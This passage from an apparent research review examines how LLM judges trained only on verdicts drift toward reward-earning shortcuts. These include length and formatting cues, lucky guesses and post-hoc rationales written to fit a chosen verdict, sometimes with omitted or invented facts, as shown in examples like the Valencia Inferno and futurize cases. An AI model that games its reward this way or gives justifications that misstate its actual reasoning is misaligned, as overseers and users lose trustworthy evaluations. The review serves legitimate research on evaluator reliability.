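Here $p_r$ is the chance that the model reaches the answer by reasoning, and $p_g$ is the chance that it gets there some other way. A judge that works out the answer to half of all pairs and guesses at random between the two answers for the rest is right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

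The researchers tested whether this matters by changing the advantage so that every correct answer had the same weight, however rare it was in its group. With a model of half a billion parameters, average accuracy on four maths tests with few possible answers rose from 38.5% under ordinary GRPO to 43.1%. On four tests with open answers, it stayed at about 30%. This pattern fits the idea that lucky guesses distort training, though none of the tests involved judging. The change stops GRPO from giving extra weight to rare correct answers, but it doesn't distinguish lucky answers from reasoned ones.

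*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares maths and judging more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked both maths solutions and the critiques that judges wrote about pairs from HelpSteer3. In maths, models very rarely gave a correct answer with an invalid solution. In judging, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

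The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a critique passed only if it resembled what the human annotators had written, and some valid critiques will have failed for making a different point. Still, the gap is large. Developers in mathematics already act on the same concern, often by dropping multiple-choice questions from their training data or rewriting them so that the model must supply the answer itself. A pairwise judge can't be trained that way, because its task is to choose between two options.

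Developers can make guessing less likely to be rewarded by requiring the right verdict with the two answers shown in each order, as one variant of J1 did. This cuts a random guesser's chance of success from one half to one quarter. It doesn't lower the chance for a judge that always picks the longer answer, because the same answer is longer in either order.

### Why careful checking gives way to cheap cues

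Rewarding only the verdict gives good and bad reasoning the same reward when they reach the same verdict, but that alone wouldn't make the reasoning worse. Bad reasoning must also be easier to produce or more reliable at reaching the correct verdict.

The most likely explanation is that superficial cues are often right. People tend to prefer detailed, well-organised answers, partly because such answers often are better. A judge that goes by length or formatting will therefore match the label more often than chance. If such a cue is right on 72% of pairs and careful checking is right on 78%, all the extra work raises the judge's expected reward by only six points. A weaker model may gain less, because a check succeeds only if every step does. In the advertisement example, trusting the heading was much easier than counting the characters correctly.

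Wang and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency, give much the same account of their own training runs. They report that checking evidence carefully correlated only weakly with the reward, so the judge stopped doing it and relied on cues that took less effort and brought about as much reward. Their verdict-only reward didn't penalize length, so the extra effort was presumably the difficulty of checking correctly, not the number of words.

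Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, point out that a judge that writes its own criteria may notice a superficial difference between answers and then turn it into a plausible rubric. If one answer is longer, for instance, the judge can give extra weight to comprehensiveness. The verdict may be right and the reasoning may follow the rubric perfectly, but the judge wrote the rubric that way only because one answer was longer. A reader would find this bias harder to spot than open praise for length.

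### The decline in a controlled comparison

Wang and colleagues trained two judges from the same starting model, with the same data and settings. They rewarded one for the verdict alone and required the other to also give reasons that matched those of human experts. They trained both with GRPO, using eight judgments per pair.

The verdict-only judge's reasons came to agree less with the experts' reasons even on HelpSteer3, the kind of data it had trained on, where it had plenty of labelled examples to learn from. Its rationale consistency there fell by about 16%, from 0.2505 to 0.2108. On creative writing, which was new to it, the score fell by about 30%, from 0.2385 to 0.1677.

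The researchers tracked how well each judge's reasons matched the experts'. The verdict-only judge's score fell steadily and ended about 24% below the other judge's. A developer watching only the verdict reward would have missed this decline, because the two judges' verdict rewards were nearly identical throughout training.

Verdict-only training also changed the kind of reasons the judge gave. Before training, most cited concrete evidence, such as the exact place where an error occurred. Afterwards, more of them were generic ("Response B is more detailed") or sounded expert without pointing to anything specific ("the code has a logical error"). Single-sided praise rose from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97%. Remarks about style alone and unverifiable claims also became more common.

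Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. The rise in single-sided praise is consistent with this but does not establish it, because they did not test what produced the verdicts. They also graded the list of reasons, so the scores would have fallen in the same way if a judge had done its checking in earlier reasoning and then written a careless list.

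One of their examples concerns a list of fighting moves for a game character called Valencia Inferno. The experts made three criticisms of the second answer: it changed the setting from "streets of rage" to "streets of anger", its list formatting was inconsistent, and it left out the section on unique abilities. Before training, the judge identified the missing section and scored 1 out of 3. After verdict-only training, it scored 0. It still flagged a misspelling of "Valencia", but it praised the first answer for including all the required sections without mentioning that the second lacked one.

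A second example is less clear. A user asks how to stop futurize, a tool that converts Python 2 programs to Python 3, from adding certain import lines. According to the experts, the option recommended in the first answer is wrong or does not exist, and the second answer omits that its own option is undocumented. After verdict-only training, the judge wrote that the first answer used the actual command-line option. Wang and colleagues call this completely wrong, and it is a fabrication, but the judge had already endorsed the same option before training. After training, it dropped a valid remark that the second answer's option was non-standard, which had earned it one of the experts' four points.

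The overall results are good evidence that verdict-only training led to more omissions and vaguer reasons. They don't show whether the judge also invented more facts, because rationale consistency doesn't account for inventions and the flaws that increased most are forms of vagueness.

*RightDiff* reports a similar decline, which it calls "rationale drift". Under a verdict-only reward, agreement with reference evidence fell steadily over 200 training steps while the verdict reward stayed about the same. The reference evidence came from a larger model, and the judge had learned to imitate that model's judgments just before this training. Some of the drop may therefore only reflect the judge moving away from the larger model's phrasing.

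*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* provides similar evidence from word counts. A judge rewarded only for its verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, and favoured words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". A judge also rewarded for resembling human critiques used 4,436, with more diagnostic words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated". But the paper gives no count for the model before training, so the difference may come from the second judge improving rather than the first judge getting worse.

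### The same training at two sizes

Lai and colleagues trained judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, rewarding only their verdicts, and checked their rationales before and after training. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, so GRPO can't explain any decline. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Starting model and test | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
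| Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |

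The larger model's reasoning got worse on all three tests. On HelpSteer3, its accuracy rose by 1.4 points, but spurious correctness rose by 6.9 points and fidelity fell by 4.4. The fall in fidelity means that training did more than add lucky verdicts to the sound ones the model already had. Some cases that it had judged correctly for good reasons must have ended up with a bad rationale or a wrong verdict.

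The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model did not follow this pattern. Its spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, and rose by one or two points on the other tests. Changes this small may be chance. On RewardBench 2, its fidelity rose by 3.7 points because accuracy improved enough to outweigh the slight rise in spurious correctness, so the judge reached more correct verdicts through good reasoning than before. Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the outcome encourages superficial heuristics over sound judgment. Their 14-billion-parameter results support this conclusion well, and much better than their 8-billion-parameter results do.

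It isn't clear why the two sizes differ. The smaller model may have had more to gain from better reasoning, at least on RewardBench 2, where its accuracy rose by 6.5 points. The larger one gained at most 1.4 points on any test, so better reasoning could earn it little extra reward, and nothing kept its existing reasoning from getting worse. But this doesn't explain HelpSteer3, where the smaller model's accuracy did not change and its rationales still did not get worse. With only one judge of each size, the difference could also come from the particular training runs.

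Differences in starting models also make the finished judges harder to compare. RRM-32B and the weaker of the two RM-R1 judges, which had the highest spurious correctness, both started from models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Without measurements of those models before the verdict-only training, we can't tell how much of the problem the judges inherited.

### When can the reward improve reasoning?

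Research on other tasks suggests that rewarding outcomes can improve reasoning, but only when accuracy rises substantially during training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's reasoning affected its answer and how verifiable that reasoning was. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. A pairwise judge that starts at chance (50%) can gain at most 50 points, and the judges in Lai and colleagues' study started well above chance. The threshold comes from a particular set of tasks and may not hold for others, but pairwise judging is far from the conditions under which this reward worked well.

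The same study found that brief supervised learning on good examples of reasoning raised both measures, which then kept improving during reinforcement learning. Such training may therefore make the reasoning less likely to get worse later, but it doesn't guarantee this for judges. The judges in *RightDiff* first imitated structured judgments from a set of 50,000 examples, and their agreement with the reference evidence still fell once the reward depended only on the verdict.

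## What else makes a judge speculate or miss the decisive fact?

Verdict-only training is only part of the explanation, because general models not trained as judges also give faulty reasons. Researchers have suggested that judges consider too many criteria at once, waver during long reasoning, fail to use knowledge they have, lack information they need, or write reasons to fit a verdict they have already reached. Missing information has the best experimental support, since the same judge makes far fewer errors when given the source behind an answer. Experiments also support the claim that judges fail to use knowledge they have. The evidence that judges consider too many criteria or waver comes mostly from reading their output, which shows the errors more clearly than their causes.

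### Too many criteria at once

Jiao and colleagues call the first of these problems *judgment diffusion*. They argue that when a judge assesses accuracy, relevance, clarity and other criteria all at once, it spreads its attention across them, examines none in depth, and so misses small errors that matter.

To support this, they measured what judges write about. They gave RRM-32B and their own judge 100 cases from each of RM-Bench's four areas, with the same limit of 16,384 tokens, and had GPT-4o assign every sentence of the judgments to one criterion. For code, they had picked cases where the verdict depended on subtle bugs. RRM used only about 25% of its tokens in these cases on how well the code worked, and much of the rest on matters such as clarity and relevance. Their own judge used over 75% of its tokens on two criteria, how well the code worked and whether its calculations were right.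 The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first covers one criterion and the second covers two.

The study is decent evidence that RRM writes about many things, but it doesn't show that this makes RRM miss errors, because it doesn't link the token shares to the cases RRM judged wrongly. A judge can identify a fatal bug in one sentence and then write ten about style. The new judge's narrower focus is also unsurprising, because it was instructed to pick one to three criteria. On RM-Bench as a whole, RRM-32B scored 84.0 and the 14-billion-parameter version of the new judge scored 85.9, a much smaller difference than in the token shares.

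Jiao and colleagues came closer to testing the cause when they removed the step in which the new judge selects its criteria, and accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points. Selecting criteria therefore probably helps a judge reach correct verdicts, but this experiment did not measure whether it also makes the judge's reasons truer or more complete.

### Wavering in long reasoning

A long rationale also gives a judge more chances to abandon a correct observation. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how long it takes to become a certified public accountant in the United States. Answer A lists four to five years of education, six to twelve months for the exam and one to two years of experience, all in one sentence. Answer B covers the stages in detail under headings. It gives two to three years for education, then explains that most states require 150 semester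 hours, which it equates to about five years of full-time study. The label favours A, and the contradiction in B should decide the case.

The judge is QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with no special training for this task. It first writes that both answers seem correct, then goes back and forth over whether the user wants a quick answer or a full overview, with several rounds of "Wait" and "Let me check again". During one of these checks, it writes that B gives both two to three years and five. It suggests that the shorter figure might be for the bachelor's degree and the longer one for the whole education, although B gives two to three years for the education stage as a whole. A few sentences later, it mentions that a bachelor's degree takes four years. It still chooses B as the more accurate and informative answer.

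QwQ first missed the contradiction and, after identifying it, invented a reading of B that removed it.

Whether wavering caused the mistake is less clear. The repeated checking exposed the contradiction, and QwQ already favoured B when it judged both answers correct. The judge that Chen and colleagues trained from QwQ also weighed both sides, but it identified the discrepancy early and treated it as decisive. They chose this case to illustrate their judge's advantage, so it can't show how often wavering leads to a wrong verdict.

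Studies of reasoning models on other tasks offer some evidence that long deliberation can hurt. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several in which accuracy rose as reasoning got longer, peaked and then fell. Wrong answers also tend to follow longer reasoning than right ones, though this may be because hard problems produce both long reasoning and mistakes. When a question lacks a necessary premise, models often notice this early and then speculate at length about what the user meant. QwQ similarly kept guessing what the user might prefer.

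Jiao and colleagues varied the amount of rechecking by training versions of their judge with one, two, three and four rounds of reasoning. Accuracy was highest with two rounds. They suggest that in later rounds the judge invents subtle errors or drifts away from the original question, but this explanation for the measured fall in accuracy is a guess.

### Does reasoning training increase hallucination?

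The evidence on hallucination in reasoning models in general is mixed. Hu and colleagues describe one study in which models hallucinated less after supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning, but more after either stage alone. Another study found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even when supervised learning came first. It attributes this to rewarding only the final answer, which gives a noisy training signal and keeps the model uncertain among many possible outputs, pushing it towards wrong ones. Longer reasoning does not reliably improve factual accuracy.

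Reinforcement learning also makes models less likely to decline questions, even ones that have no answer. This may matter for pairwise judges, which usually have to choose even when two answers are equally good, and then justify a preference that nothing in the answers supports. But the studies tested models that answer questions, so it is still unknown whether the same training makes judges invent more errors.

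### Solving a problem and judging answers to it

A judge can go wrong even on a question that it is able to answer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, call this the *solve-to-judge gap*. They had models solve problems with known answers and, separately, judge pairs of answers to the same problems. The gap is the share of solved problems that the model then judged wrongly:

$$\text{gap} = P(j = 0 \mid s = 1)$$

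Here $s = 1$ means the model solved the problem, and $j = 0$ means it gave the wrong verdict. The gap ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across the models tested. A judge that chose at random would have a gap of 50%.

In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the user asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on $y = f(x)$. Substituting $x = 4$ gives $7 = 3f(8) + 1$, so $f(8) = 2$, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved the problem correctly when asked to. As a judge, it accepted an answer that gave the point as (2, 2) and wrongly wrote that the answer with (8, 2), which matched its own solution, had deduced the point incorrectly.

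To see what was holding the judges back, Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt. All the models then judged about 95% of pairs correctly. Evidently they can easily compare answers with a known solution, but have trouble finding or using the solution while judging. Not all of this improvement comes from closing the gap, since the correct answer also helps on problems the model could not have solved.

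They also tested the cause through training. Qwen2.5-7B began with an average gap of 37.3% on three sets of problems. Training on the verdict alone reduced the gap to 30.4%. Making the judge write its own solution before comparing the answers, and splitting the reward equally between that solution and the verdict, reduced it to 21.1%. Rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%, so practice at solving does not by itself teach a model to base its verdict on the solution. Telling the judge to solve the problem is not enough either. RM-R1's prompt does this for reasoning tasks, but its 7-billion-parameter version, built on a Qwen2.5 model, still had a gap of 31.2%.

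Some of the measured gap may come from lucky guesses. GPQA, one of the three problem sets, consists of difficult four-option science questions, so a model can "solve" a question by guessing and then fail to judge it because it never knew the answer. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was largest on GPQA, at 44.5%, but it was still 33.7% on the MATH problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely. The gap also counts only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't measure how often a judge reached the right verdict without using the solution it could have found.

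### Information the judge never saw

However well a judge reasons, it cannot catch some errors without seeing the sources behind a reply. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

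Kumar and colleagues then ran the comparison on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, changing only whether the judge saw that document. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of errors a judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone. Chance is 0.5. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so even the most expensive judge did far worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

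Missing information leads to fabrication as well as omission. In answers that contained no errors, the three judges flagged 73–80% of the text without the source and 25–57% with it. The table shows the same effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash on sentences from news summaries, along with its results when it received a correct summary written by a person.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
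|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article made it slightly worse at finding errors but much less likely to flag correct sentences as errors. Adding a reference summary undid most of this benefit. Kumar and colleagues think the judge compared the two summaries instead of searching the article, and so reported any fact missing from the reference as unsupported, but they did not test this explanation separately. On questions with one correct answer, however, adding a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, which is consistent with the large improvement in *S2J*.

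Irrelevant material can also lead a judge to invent errors. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with one from another case, false accusations rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the true source. Mixing the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents had a smaller effect, reducing the share of errors found by only two to five percentage points. A judge can therefore handle a fair amount of irrelevant text as long as the relevant text is there. This suggests that extra text alone is not the main problem, though it does not refute judgment diffusion, which concerns too many criteria.

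These experiments differ from reward modelling. The judges looked for errors in single texts instead of comparing two answers, and their instructions listed kinds of errors to find. For several of the tests, including the one in the table, the researchers ran the judge three times and counted an error if any run reported it, which increases the number of false accusations. Their theory, drawn mostly from cybernetics, the study of control systems, predicted the results poorly. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set in advance. But the comparisons with and without the source don't depend on that theory, and they are the most direct evidence for any cause in this section.

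A generative reward model usually sees only the prompt and the answers, so it has to rely on memory for anything else. In the earlier futurize case, the judge had no documentation where it could look up the recommended option.

### Reasons written to fit a verdict

A judge may have all the information it needs and still decide on some other basis. Tapwal and colleagues tested this with labels, as in the earlier experiment with dates, but looked at how the explanations changed, including when the verdict stayed the same.

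They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. (Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties.) Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

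- *Blind*: no labels.
- *Truth*: the correct labels or, for two paraphrases by the same model, a fixed assignment of the labels.
- *Flip*: the labels swapped.
- *Placebo*: a credible badge that carries no information.
- *Reveal-After*: the swapped labels, followed by the correct ones and a chance to revise.

The labels changed many verdicts. Gemma-2-9B preferred summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 blind comparisons, and in all 1,000 when that summary had the language-model label. It still chose summary 1 in 800 cases after the labels were swapped, so favouring that label does not by itself explain its choices. The other four judges chose summary 1 in 750 to 1,000 cases after the swap. Tapwal and colleagues describe the labels' influence on this result as negligible in one place and strong in another. Adding labels appears to have affected the judges, for reasons that remain unclear.

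To measure changes in the explanations, they took the cases in which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the distance

$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for the greatest possible difference. They also checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or to a description of the other one.

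The average distance was about 0.75 to 0.81, which the paper interprets as substantial rewriting. This number is hard to accept as it stands, because by the formula two explanations with nothing in common would score about 0.5, and the distances in another of the paper's experiments were below 0.2. The paper also doesn't test a harmless change to the prompt, which might have altered the wording too. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the favoured label, compared with 25–35% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 10% for the other three judges. Without the same figure for unlabelled summaries, we can't tell how much of this the labels caused.

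When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, judges chose it 4 to 11 percentage points more often, and 30–55% of their explanations used language that matched the padding. This is what one would expect if a judge favors length and then justifies its choice by citing detail.

The judges also never declared a tie in the blind comparisons, although people rated nearly all the pairs they checked as ties. Each judge therefore wrote 1,000 explanations for preferences that mostly had little basis. The published prompt listed a tie as a possible verdict, but the paper describes these judges as forced to pick a side, so it is unclear whether they could have declared one.

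Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only summarisation, gave no confidence intervals and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. Another limitation is that their prompt asked the judges for a verdict before an explanation, whereas a generative reward model writes its reasons first.

A judge that writes its reasons first may still not base its verdict on them. According to Hu and colleagues, reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones, but they still often omit hints that changed their answers. In artificial tasks, models also reached correct answers after invalid reasoning, and training them on corrupted reasoning did little harm to their accuracy. It is therefore plausible that a verdict-trained judge picks a winner and then praises it, as suggested earlier, but nobody has yet shown this by changing such a judge's reasons and checking whether its verdict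 changes too.

### Do stronger models outgrow these errors?

Stronger models should make some of these errors less often. In *S2J*, models that solved more problems also judged more pairs correctly, and the strongest general models had the lowest rates of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3. But in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, greater ability did not make up for a missing source document. Without it, the three judges scored almost the same, though their prices differed more than tenfold.

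It is harder to tell what happens when no document or calculation can settle the matter. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

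With only 92 pairs, a judge guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in nineteen tests out of twenty. The best August result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November scores don't prove that newer models have become worse at this. But those scores show no sign of improvement either, even though the same generation of models is far better at mathematics and programming. Both tests measured only verdicts, so we can't tell whether the models overlooked the experts' reasons, invented flaws in the proposals, or saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently.

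## Does it help to train on selected reasoning paths?

Training a judge on selected examples of reasoning makes its verdicts more accurate, but most of the benefit comes from simply keeping the examples that reach the right verdict. In the clearest test, choosing carefully among those examples added only 0.26 to 0.81 percentage points to accuracy. ReasonGRM also aims to reduce fabrication and omission through better examples, but it measures only verdicts, and its filter does not check whether the reasons are true.

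### How ReasonGRM picks its examples

A *reasoning path* is everything a judge writes to reach a verdict. Chen and colleagues, who developed ReasonGRM, give an example of how two paths to the same verdict can differ in value. A judge compares an answer that promises to ask the user questions with one that asks a question immediately, as the instructions require. In a poor path, the judge prefers the promise. In a meandering path, it prefers the actual question, but only after much doubt. In a direct path, it points out at once which answer followed the instructions. Checking the verdict removes only the poor path. Chen and colleagues wanted to remove the meandering path too, because they blame speculative reasoning for much of what judges invent or overlook.

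Their training has four steps:

1. **Reinforcement learning on verdicts.** They start from QwQ-32B and a set of about 80,000 labelled pairs called Skywork. GRPO rewards the model for correct verdicts and nothing else, and skips any pair on which its sampled verdicts are all right or all wrong. They call the result LRM-Zero.
2. **Selection.** LRM-Zero writes several judgments of each pair. A program discards those with the wrong verdict and keeps the one with the highest score on a measure called $R^*$.
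3. **Imitation.** They fine-tune the original QwQ-32B, not LRM-Zero, on the selected judgments.
4. **Hard cases.** The fine-tuned model judges every pair several times, and they collect the pairs on which it was wrong at least once. A last round of GRPO uses only these pairs and again rewards only the verdict.

ReasonGRM needs no human explanations and no examples written by a stronger model. But its first and last stages use verdict-only training, which made rationales worse in several of the experiments described earlier. If ReasonGRM gives sounder reasons than other judges, the selection step is the most likely cause.

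### What does R* measure?

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. $R^*$ uses the probabilities of the tokens that LRM-Zero actually wrote:

$$R^* = \left(\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{i=1}^{L_r} p_i\right)\times\left(\frac{1}{L_a}\sum_{j=1}^{L_a} q_j\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token of the reasoning, $q_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th token of the verdict, and $L_r$ and $L_a$ are the lengths of the reasoning and the verdict. A score near 1 means the model gave every token a probability close to 1.

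Selecting paths by their average token probability should favour direct ones, because hesitation is hard to predict. After "Wait" or "Let me check again", a model could continue in many ways, so its next tokens tend to have lower probabilities. But the average doesn't penalise length itself, so a long, rambling path can score as well as a short one if each step is predictable. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the average would be 0.9 at any length, while the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the token probabilities, would be about 0.12 for 20 tokens and 0.00003 for 100.

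The reasoning paths and probabilities in this example are invented. A user asks when people first landed on the Moon. Answer A is "20 July 1969", and answer B is "20 July 1968, with Apollo 11". The label marks A as the better answer, and all three paths reach the same verdict.

| Invented path | Average for reasoning | Average for verdict | $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "The landing was in 1969. B gives 1968, so A is better." | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.843 |
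| Hesitant: "Both look right. Wait, B has 1968. Apollo 8 flew that year, but it only orbited the Moon. A is better." | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.684 |
| Fluent: "A is correct. B gives the wrong year and misspells Armstrong's name, so A is better." | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.891 |

As intended, the direct path scores higher than the hesitant one. But the fluent path scores highest, even though it is the only one with a fabrication (B never mentions Armstrong). $R^*$ measures the model's confidence, which can be high even when a claim is false. The program would therefore select the fluent path and rank the hesitant one last, although in the hesitant path the judge checked its facts and corrected itself.

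Averaging token probabilities also hides isolated fabrications, because a false line number or a wrong name may be only one token long. In a path of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.90 each, replacing one with a token of probability 0.01 lowers the average only from 0.900 to 0.891.

The score can fail to penalise an omission. A path that calls A "clear and concise" and never mentions the year contains no improbable claim, and the formula has no term for missing facts. $R^*$ may even favour such stock phrases because they are easy to predict.

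The second factor probably does little to distinguish the paths. The program has already removed the paths with wrong verdicts, and each verdict is a letter inside double square brackets. If "" and "" are each one token and the model gives both a probability of 1, a probability of 0.70 for the letter still gives an average of 0.90 across the three tokens.

### How much did the selection add?

Chen and colleagues tested ReasonGRM on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness in more than 49 real-world scenarios. ReasonGRM averaged 83.3 across the three, compared with 81.5 for the best earlier generative judge, a version of RM-R1. It beat that judge on all three, with the largest lead on RM-Bench (86.3 against 83.9). On RMB it scored 71.3, below GPT-4o's 73.8.

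Part of this lead may come from the starting model. QwQ-32B scored 90.43 on RewardBench before any of the training, already close to the RM-R1 judge's 90.9. The paper gives no scores for untrained QwQ on the other two benchmarks. On RewardBench, it shows how the score changed from stage to stage (the overall score also includes the benchmark's reasoning part):

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Overall |
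|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B before training | 95.25 | 80.48 | 88.51 | 90.43 |
| LRM-Zero, after reinforcement learning on verdicts | 91.62 | 86.51 | 91.42 | 91.98 |
| QwQ-32B after imitating the selected paths | 92.60 | 86.18 | 91.82 | 92.11 |
| ReasonGRM, after the hard cases | 96.09 | 83.55 | 90.81 | 92.30 |

Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, which produced LRM-Zero, accounts for 1.55 of the 1.87 points gained over untrained QwQ. LRM-Zero then wrote the selected reasoning paths, and the model that imitated them scored only 0.13 points higher than LRM-Zero. Chen and colleagues credit the imitation stage with a further 1.68 points, but they measure that gain from untrained QwQ, not from LRM-Zero.

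The last round raised ReasonGRM's overall score by 0.19 points. Judging by the size of each part of the benchmark, the model gained about twelve correct verdicts on ordinary chat but lost about twelve on hard chat. That is a poor trade for a judge meant to notice decisive details, since a missed detail is more likely to matter on the harder pairs.

A separate experiment better isolates the effect of $R^*$. Chen and colleagues trained three smaller models on LRM-Zero's correct judgments, choosing the judgments either by $R^*$ or at random. The table gives the RewardBench scores.

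| Model | Before training | Random correct judgments | Chosen by $R^*$ | Added by $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.30 | 81.85 | 82.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.78 | 84.12 | 84.92 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.28 | 88.81 | 89.62 | 0.81 |

Imitating random correct judgments raised the scores by 4 to 11 points, and selecting them with $R^*$ added less than one more point. Chen and colleagues call the improvement significant, but they give one score per model and no margin of error. If $R^*$ made no difference, it would still come out ahead on all three models by chance about one time in eight. It probably picks slightly better training examples, perhaps only because predictable text is easier to imitate. Comparing $R^*$ with a simpler rule, such as picking the shortest correct path, would help to settle this.

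The training data may also have weakened the check on verdicts. When Chen and colleagues prepared the Skywork pairs for RM-R1, they found that in about 30% of them, mostly on maths and code, the rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker and the preferred answer did not. They removed those pairs. The ReasonGRM paper names the same dataset and does not mention removing any pairs. A judge can get such a pair right just by noticing the marker, and the program may then keep the judge's reasons, whatever they are.

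### Did the reasons improve?

All these scores measure how often the verdicts are correct. Chen and colleagues' only evidence about the quality of the reasons is the accountancy case, in which ReasonGRM treated the contradiction about years of study as decisive and QwQ explained it away. They did not count false claims or missing facts before and after training, or test whether paths with a high $R^*$ contain fewer of them. They also doubt that $R^*$ suits data with open-ended answers, which make up much of what people need generative judges to assess.

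Reward models with similar verdict scores can differ widely in how often their reasons are faulty. The two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 have almost the same average over the three benchmarks, 81.5 for the one built on a DeepSeek model and 81.2 for the one built on an ordinary Qwen model. But when Lai and colleagues checked the rationales on HelpSteer3, they found faulty reasons behind 50.7% of the DeepSeek version's correct verdicts and 32.9% of the Qwen version's. The Qwen version also did better on the other two datasets they used.

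The Qwen judge first learned to imitate rationales by Claude and o3, while the DeepSeek judge went straight to reinforcement learning. Good examples may have made the Qwen judge's reasons sounder, but this comparison is only weak evidence because the judges also had different starting models and instructions.

### Where else can the examples come from?

Other developers train models to imitate reasoning from stronger models or from models that explain a given verdict. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to argue for whichever answer it is given. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to explain labels, then uses it to write rationales for over a million pairs. The table compares how each team gets and filters its examples.

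| Judge | Who writes the reasoning | Does the writer know the verdict first? | What the filter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonGRM | An earlier version of the judge | No | The verdict, then the model's confidence |
| RM-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | Only o3, for about a quarter of the examples | The verdict |
| Think-J | DeepSeek-R1, then the judge and a critic | Only the critic | The verdict |
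| GRAM-R² | A model trained on human explanations | Yes | Confidence in the label, and how specific and well-formed the reasons are |

A writer that already knows the verdict can always produce a reason for it, so training examples are easy to produce this way. But such a rationale cannot show how anyone reached the verdict. A judge that imitates it learns to give reasons before its verdict, using examples whose writer started with the verdict. ReasonGRM avoids this problem because LRM-Zero had to find each verdict itself.

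### Rationales from stronger models

Chen and colleagues measured how much RM-R1 gained from *distillation*, which means training a model to copy a stronger model's output, in this case its written rationales. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same 9,000 or so pairs. It averaged 76.6 over the three benchmarks when trained on the correct verdicts alone, and 79.2 when trained on the rationales as well. Training on verdicts from the full training set, which was about eight times as large, gave an average of only 77.4. Most of the benefit from rationales appeared on RMB, where the score rose by 5.1 points, compared with 0.2 on RewardBench.

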